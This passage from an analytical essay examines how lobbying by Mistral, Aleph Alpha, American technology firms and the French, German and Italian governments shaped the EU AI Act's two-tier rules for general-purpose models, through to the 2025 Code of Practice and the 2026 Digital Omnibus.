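O's dates are wrong on one point, since he had already signed a letter attacking the Parliament's rules for foundation models in June 2023. But he has a better case for having been consistent than his critics allow. A person can want strict rules for risky uses and none for the underlying model, and O told the inquiry that he regretted the postponement of the Act's high-risk duties, including those that affect his new company, which makes educational products for children. The French presidency proposed duties for builders of general-purpose AI in May 2022, the month he left office, which is a little awkward for him. However, those duties were tied to high-risk uses, and a presidency drafts compromises that need not match its own minister's views.

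### How the negotiations broke down

Negotiators seemed to agree on the tiered approach to foundation models at the trilogue of 24 October 2023. Late that month, French, German and Italian officials met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. Afterwards, Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI".

On 9 November the three governments opposed binding rules for foundation models in the Council working party preparing the next round of talks. The following day, the Parliament's negotiators ended a technical meeting early because the Council's side could no longer offer terms they thought it had accepted. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 13 November that the fate of the whole law was now uncertain. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left the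 room he would have given the Act "maybe 0% or 10% chance".

The Council's voting rules explain his pessimism. The Council needed a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so the three could not formally stop the law alone, but they could have done so with any fourth country.

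### What the three governments proposed instead

On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in a non-paper of about two pages, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", much as Mensch had written that week. They accepted regulation of general-purpose AI systems, meaning ready-to-use products such as chatbots, but wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the foundation models inside those products.

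The mandatory part was the model card, a document describing a model's workings, capabilities and limits. The governments gave examples of its contents: the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. An AI governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report breaches of the code to it, and it should make suspected violations public.

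The governments wrote that "no sanctions would be applied initially." Sanctions could follow only after an observation period, if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements and failed to correct the problem. The EU would first have to analyse the failures and assess the impact of a sanctions system. A developer that published no model card in the first year would therefore have risked bad publicity but no fine, and one that honestly described a dangerous model in its card might not have broken any transparency requirement.

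Model cards would still have helped downstream firms. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, could have seen whether anyone had tested the model for bias. But the non-paper did not clearly require developers to run such tests, and without sanctions the toolmaker would have depended on the developer's goodwill.

The Commission responded with a compromise text that kept the tiers, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Another technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress, Agence Europe reported in *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

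### Why oppose rules aimed mainly at American companies?

France, Germany and Italy wrote that they were "opposed to a two-tier approach" but gave no reason. The approach should have appealed to governments that wanted leading European AI companies, because its strictest duties would have applied to the most capable models, which at the time came mostly from American companies. Mistral and Aleph Alpha would have had only the basic duties.

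The three governments probably did not object mainly to the basic duties. Those duties concerned transparency, as did the model cards the governments proposed, although the cards came without sanctions.

A more likely reason is that the governments expected their own companies to reach the upper tier. Mistral was raising money to compete with OpenAI and Google, and Mensch had told the October conference that many European customers would not want to rely on American providers. A threshold that exempted Mistral in 2023 could have covered it a year or two later, just as it began to succeed. In his 2026 testimony, O argued that powerful models would become easier to train, so a threshold based on a model's power would eventually cover small companies too. He preferred to base strict duties on risky uses or on a company's number of users, the criterion EU law applies to very large online platforms.

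The governments also had a respectable legal argument. In 2021 the Commission had proposed to regulate only the uses of AI. France, Germany and Italy had welcomed that proposal from the beginning, and they reminded the other negotiators of this. The idea was older than Mistral, so its appearance in the non-paper doesn't prove that Mistral put it there.

But the legal argument doesn't explain why they objected so late, after the tiers had seemed settled. National industrial interest explains this better. According to IAPP, France and Germany argued that European companies such as Mistral would suffer under the proposed rules. Habeck was franker, saying that "if Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much". The start-ups evidently told ministers what they already wanted to hear and gave them specific provisions to oppose.

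Italy fits this explanation less well. It had no company comparable to Mistral or Aleph Alpha, and Corporate Europe Observatory's account describes no similar campaign in Rome. Italian officials took part in the October meeting and joined France and Germany in the non-paper, but their reasons are much less clear.

### The replies

Opponents of the non-paper, including the researcher Jascha Bareis in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), argued that regulating only applications would leave faults in the models themselves. A fault in one model can reappear in every application built on it, and each application's maker would then have to find it separately.

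A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November. Bareis reports that they warned that if the Act no longer covered foundation models, "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure". The Mozilla Foundation, which promotes an open internet, was more conciliatory and thought there was a middle ground all sides could accept.

Bareis blames "BigTech" in the title of his essay, but the governments that halted the talks were defending European start-ups. Critics had a possible answer to this objection a few months later.

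### Was Mistral working for Microsoft?

In late February 2024, less than three months after the political deal on the Act, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had already been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying. He said many people involved in the Act had noticed that Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbied less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

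Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front. The French government denied that it had known about the two companies' partnership while it was negotiating the Act. According to Assemblée nationale records, a deputy asked the responsible minister about Mistral's retreat from open source. Mistral had built its reputation on models that anyone could download and modify, so the question was partly whether it was still the kind of company France had defended.

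Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said that the investment talks had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, concluded that they had overlapped with Mistral's campaign. That is probably right, but "some months" is vague. Four months of talks would have begun in late October, before the breakdown, and three months of talks would have begun in late November, after the three governments had published their non-paper. Either way, the talks would have begun after Mistral's founders signed the open letter in June. Mistral therefore probably opposed the rules before any negotiations with Microsoft.

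The two companies also asked for different things. In its October paper, Microsoft had accepted rules for the most capable models, whereas Mistral opposed regulating models at all. If Microsoft was secretly directing Mistral, it was having Mistral argue against Microsoft's written position. This is possible, since a company can publicly ask for a rule it hopes others will defeat, but there is no direct evidence for it.

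Microsoft's €15 million was also a small sum for Mistral. In December 2023, days after the deal on the Act, Mistral had announced a $415 million round at a valuation of about $2 billion, from investors that included the American firms Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed, Nvidia and Salesforce. Microsoft's investment was less than 1% of that valuation, and access to its servers and customers was probably worth more to Mistral. For those worried about American money in a supposed European champion, the round two months earlier had already brought in much more of it.

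Both companies gained from lighter rules on models, which is enough to explain why Microsoft might have let Mistral do the arguing. Mistral's silence about the talks is more serious, because if the talks had begun by November, ministers who were defending the company as an independent European rival to the American firms lacked a fact they would have wanted to know. The French inquiry had a chance to establish the dates in May 2026, when Mensch and O testified under oath on consecutive days. The deputies asked Mensch whether Americans could buy Mistral, and he answered that its mission was to stay independent. They did not ask either man when the talks with Microsoft had started.

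## Did the lobbying change the law?

The last trilogue began at 3 p.m. on 6 December 2023. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators had settled the rules for general-purpose AI by the time they adjourned 22 hours later. France, Germany and Italy lost on their main point, since the Act has two tiers of binding rules for models. But most of the companies' requests succeeded at least in part, some of them well before December.

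### The final week

On 28 November the Spanish presidency offered the governments a compromise with "only very limited obligations" for general-purpose models, according to the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). Stricter duties would apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that any harm could spread widely through the EU. The presidency proposed two tests for these models: more than 10^26 calculations in training and at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Probably no model then on the market had been trained with that many calculations.

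By 6 December, about a week after the earlier draft, the negotiators had the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), which was stricter for the top tier of models and lighter for the rest. It lowered the threshold to 10^25 and dropped the test based on business users. It also made red-teaming compulsory for the most powerful models and removed the duty to evaluate ordinary ones.

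The adopted Act keeps this structure:

- Article 51 puts a model in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has them. The Commission can also designate other models, and it must update the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary.
- Article 52 gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission that a model meets the test. They may argue that it poses no systemic risk all the same.
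- Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For open-source models outside the upper tier, only the copyright policy and the summary are compulsory.
- Article 54 requires most providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there.
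- Article 55 requires providers in the upper tier to evaluate and red-team their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.
- Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply.

In the hiring example, the software firm has the high-risk duties, and the model's builder must tell it what the model can and can't do. A company that sells a complete system rather than a model doesn't have to give its documentation to a firm that turns the system into a high-risk one, provided the company clearly ruled out that change. This exception was already in an earlier *Preparation for the trilogue* dated 24 November, and is a narrower version of the disclaimer that France had offered builders in 2022.

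### Which systems escape the high-risk list?

Article 6 exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A program that converts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify, but one that ranks applicants would not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. In EU law, profiling means using personal data to evaluate people automatically, for example by predicting how well they will do a job.

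This closes much of the loophole for ranking tools in OpenAI's 2022 wording. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines also interpret the exemptions narrowly. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a provider can't avoid high-risk status for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

The final procedure is friendlier to companies than the Parliament's version. The Parliament wanted a provider that considered its system harmless to notify the national authority, which would have had three months to object. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider documents its own assessment and registers the system, and it has to show the authority the assessment only if asked.

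### Requests and results

| Request | Who asked | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk status for general-purpose AI | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | No automatic high-risk status | No automatic high-risk status | Met |
| Duties only on "deployers", meaning firms that apply a model | Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Aleph Alpha | Duties on risk, data and safety for all foundation-model providers | Transparency and copyright duties for all model providers, safety duties for the most powerful models | Partly met |
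| No tiers | France, Germany, Italy | The same basic duties for all foundation models, more for generative ones | Two tiers | Refused |
| Codes of conduct without sanctions | France, Germany, Italy | Binding duties | Binding duties and fines, with codes as one way to comply | Partly met |
| No copyright summary | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Public summary of copyrighted training data | Public summary of all training content | Refused |
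| No mandatory independent experts | Google, Microsoft | Independent experts as an example of a suitable method | No such requirement | Met |
| No environmental reporting | Google, Meta; Microsoft wanted energy only | Reduce energy use and waste, and measure environmental impact | Document energy use for the authorities | Partly met |
| Exemptions for systems that merely assist a human decision | OpenAI | Exempt without significant risk, but notify the authority | Four exemptions, never for profiling | Partly met |

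The two complete successes are weaker evidence of lobbying's effect in late 2023 than they seem. The Parliament had already given up automatic high-risk status by June. Its text also mentioned independent experts only after the words "such as", so it arguably already allowed companies to use other methods.

The companies gained most on the requirements for bias and risk. The Parliament's version would have required every foundation-model provider to check its data sources for bias and reduce foreseeable risks. Under the final Act, a provider below the top tier only has to document whatever it did to detect bias. If it did nothing, a software firm that builds a hiring tool on that model may learn this from the documentation, but will still have to deal with the consequences itself.

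Environmental reporting requirements also shrank considerably. Providers must record how much energy a model consumed. SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, points out that an estimate based on computing resources is enough when the real figure is unknown. Providers don't have to publish the figure or report water use. This is close to what Microsoft had wanted. *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission was considering energy labels for models but had no legal basis for them in the Act.

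The companies clearly lost on copyright. The final law requires providers, even open-source ones, to publish a summary of all their training content, not just copyrighted works. But they can describe their main data collections in general terms without listing individual works. The European Commission developed the template for the summary after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses, according to its *General FAQ*. By March 2026, providers had published summaries, which Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) examined in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*.

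Google opposed thresholds based on training calculations or user numbers, with mixed results. The law kept the threshold based on training calculations, but the number of business users became only one of the criteria the Commission can consider when it designates a model.

The three governments wanted codes without sanctions, and it is generous to call that request "partly met". They got codes, and a year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. But they had wanted to leave fines for later, and the Act already contained them.

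### The Parliament's text was not the law

In June 2023 Perrigo wrote that several of OpenAI's proposals had entered "the final text of the E.U. law". Perrigo added in the same sentence that the Parliament had approved this text and that a last round of negotiations would follow, so the text was the Parliament's negotiating position. In March 2024 the Parliament adopted a new position that formally replaced the June amendments and became the basis of the law (European Parliament, 2024).

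The mistake doesn't affect Perrigo's main finding, because the final Act doesn't automatically classify general-purpose AI as high-risk. But mistaking the June text for the law would mislead readers about generative models, because that text specifically required every provider to build in safeguards against illegal content, and Article 53 of the final Act does not.

His article also quoted Daniel Leufer of Access Now, who said a new exemption for systems that merely assist a human decision "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". OpenAI had sent its White Paper in September 2022, and by December the Council's position exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The order of events fits Leufer's suggestion, but the exemption applied to the entire high-risk list, including uses that OpenAI had shown no particular interest in, and other companies also stood to gain from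 it.

In February 2023, Schyns of Corporate Europe Observatory thought it highly unlikely that the EU would impose strict duties on general-purpose AI. This forecast was correct for most models but too pessimistic for the most powerful ones, because Article 55 imposes duties on testing, risk reduction and security that go well beyond transparency. Schyns was writing before the Parliament had proposed any rules for foundation models, and few people would have predicted those either.

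### Did the companies capture the process?

In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha, together with the large technology companies, had "successfully captured the policy-making process". It argued that the two start-ups had "tipped the scales" through France and Germany, and that most models now faced only transparency rules. It noted that GPT-4 was then the only system above the threshold for further rules.

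Both start-ups were pleased with the result. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Andrulis said that "a lot of work led to significant improvements on the finish line".

Mensch's satisfaction is weak evidence of capture, because Mistral was in the lower tier and would also have been there under the October plan that the three governments rejected. Andrulis's remark is stronger evidence, because he credited late changes. He did not name them, but in the final days the negotiators dropped the test based on business users and the evaluation of ordinary models.

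Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs leading the Parliament's work on the Act, had set a different standard two weeks before the deal. "We are not prepared to accept light self-regulation for the most powerful models," he said in ANSA's *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules* (2023), though he was open to narrowing the scope of the rules. By this standard, the Parliament did not give in. Benifei had an interest in claiming success, but he set the standard before he knew the result.

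Fortune (2023) quotes another MEP, Axel Voss, as saying that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties. The Act imposes transparency and information duties on all model providers, but requires specific cybersecurity measures only from those in the upper tier.

The best evidence against capture is that the threshold fell tenfold in the last week, from a level that probably no existing model reached to one that covered GPT-4. This should not have happened if the three governments and the start-ups had controlled the outcome. The drafts don't show who insisted on the change, although it fits Benifei's demand.

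The best evidence for the watchdogs' view is that the Parliament's duties on data and risk, which applied to all foundation models in June, had disappeared for ordinary ones by 28 November. Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments were all opposing broad duties in those months, and together they probably weakened the rules for ordinary models. It is much harder to say how much of this was due to the start-ups alone, because the Spanish presidency had proposed the tiers in October, before the November revolt.

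Corporate Europe Observatory lists "fundamental rights checks" among the duties that the negotiators deleted. The Act has no general duty of this kind for ordinary models, but it does require public bodies and some private deployers to assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights. The Council had not wanted this requirement, but the Spanish presidency told governments that some version of it was "absolutely necessary" for a deal with the Parliament.

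### Other reasons for the result

Industrial policy could have led to much of the same opposition without lobbying. Macron was calling for regulation that was "not punitive", and the start-ups had little need to persuade ministers who already wanted a national AI industry.

Many officials also doubted that they could write lasting rules for a technology that was changing every few months. The final Act reflects these doubts. It lets the Commission amend the threshold and providers contest their classification, and it leaves the details to codes of practice. Companies had asked for some of this flexibility, but it can also work against them, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

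ChatGPT increased the pressure to regulate. The Council had put off the question of general-purpose AI in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within months, the Parliament was writing duties for foundation models directly into the law. Public attention had made these duties hard to leave out, whatever companies said in private. The companies ended up with more regulation than the Commission had proposed in its 2021 draft.

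The election calendar also pushed both sides towards compromise. Elections to the Parliament were due in June 2024, and IAPP (2023) reported that failure to agree in December could delay the Act by at least another year. Negotiations would then have resumed with a new Parliament, a new Commission and Hungary holding the Council presidency. This gave the three governments leverage over MEPs who did not want to lose years of work, but the governments also risked being blamed if the talks collapsed.

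The Parliament also had other priorities in the same package, notably limits on police use of facial recognition. MEPs may have accepted weaker rules for ordinary models to secure those priorities, though no public record shows such a trade.

Legal scholars have compared the texts. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* calls the regulation of model providers one of the "most contentious and heavily lobbied topics" of the trilogues. It finds that the deal took much of its substance from the Parliament and its structure from the Council, with guidance from the Commission and ideas from the EU's laws on online platforms. No scholarly study seems to trace individual provisions of the Act back to particular lobbyists. Meta's 134-page table would be a good place to start, because a researcher could check whether its wording appears in later drafts but not earlier ones.

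### The Code of Practice and the Digital Omnibus

After the deal, the dispute moved to the Code of Practice, which would turn the Act's general duties into specific measures. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had better access than other participants, including separate workshops, to the independent experts drafting the code.

The law itself had made unequal access likely. Under the draft of 6 December 2023, the AI Office, the Commission's new body for overseeing models, could invite providers to help draw up codes, while civil society "may support the process". Article 56 makes a similar distinction. The distinction had a practical basis, since providers knew how their models worked and would have to carry out the measures. But it also let them negotiate their own duties in meetings their critics could not attend.

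The Code, published in July 2025, partly reversed the companies' success on independent experts. It generally requires signatories to arrange independent outside evaluations of the most powerful models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where no qualified evaluator is available. Google, which in 2023 had opposed compulsory outside testing for all, signed the Code, as did Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, but Meta refused.

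The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) had announced. Providers of models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could fine model providers only from 2 August 2026. Fines could reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

By then the EU had amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026. The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to Articles 51 and 53, so the tiers, the 10^25 threshold and the training summary remain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also makes one check that Google had called difficult somewhat easier by letting model providers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias.

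The Omnibus mainly affects the last row of the table, where it changes the timing. It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU said it did this because technical standards and national authorities were not ready and compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. Whether a hiring tool qualifies for an exemption therefore matters little until 2 December 2027.
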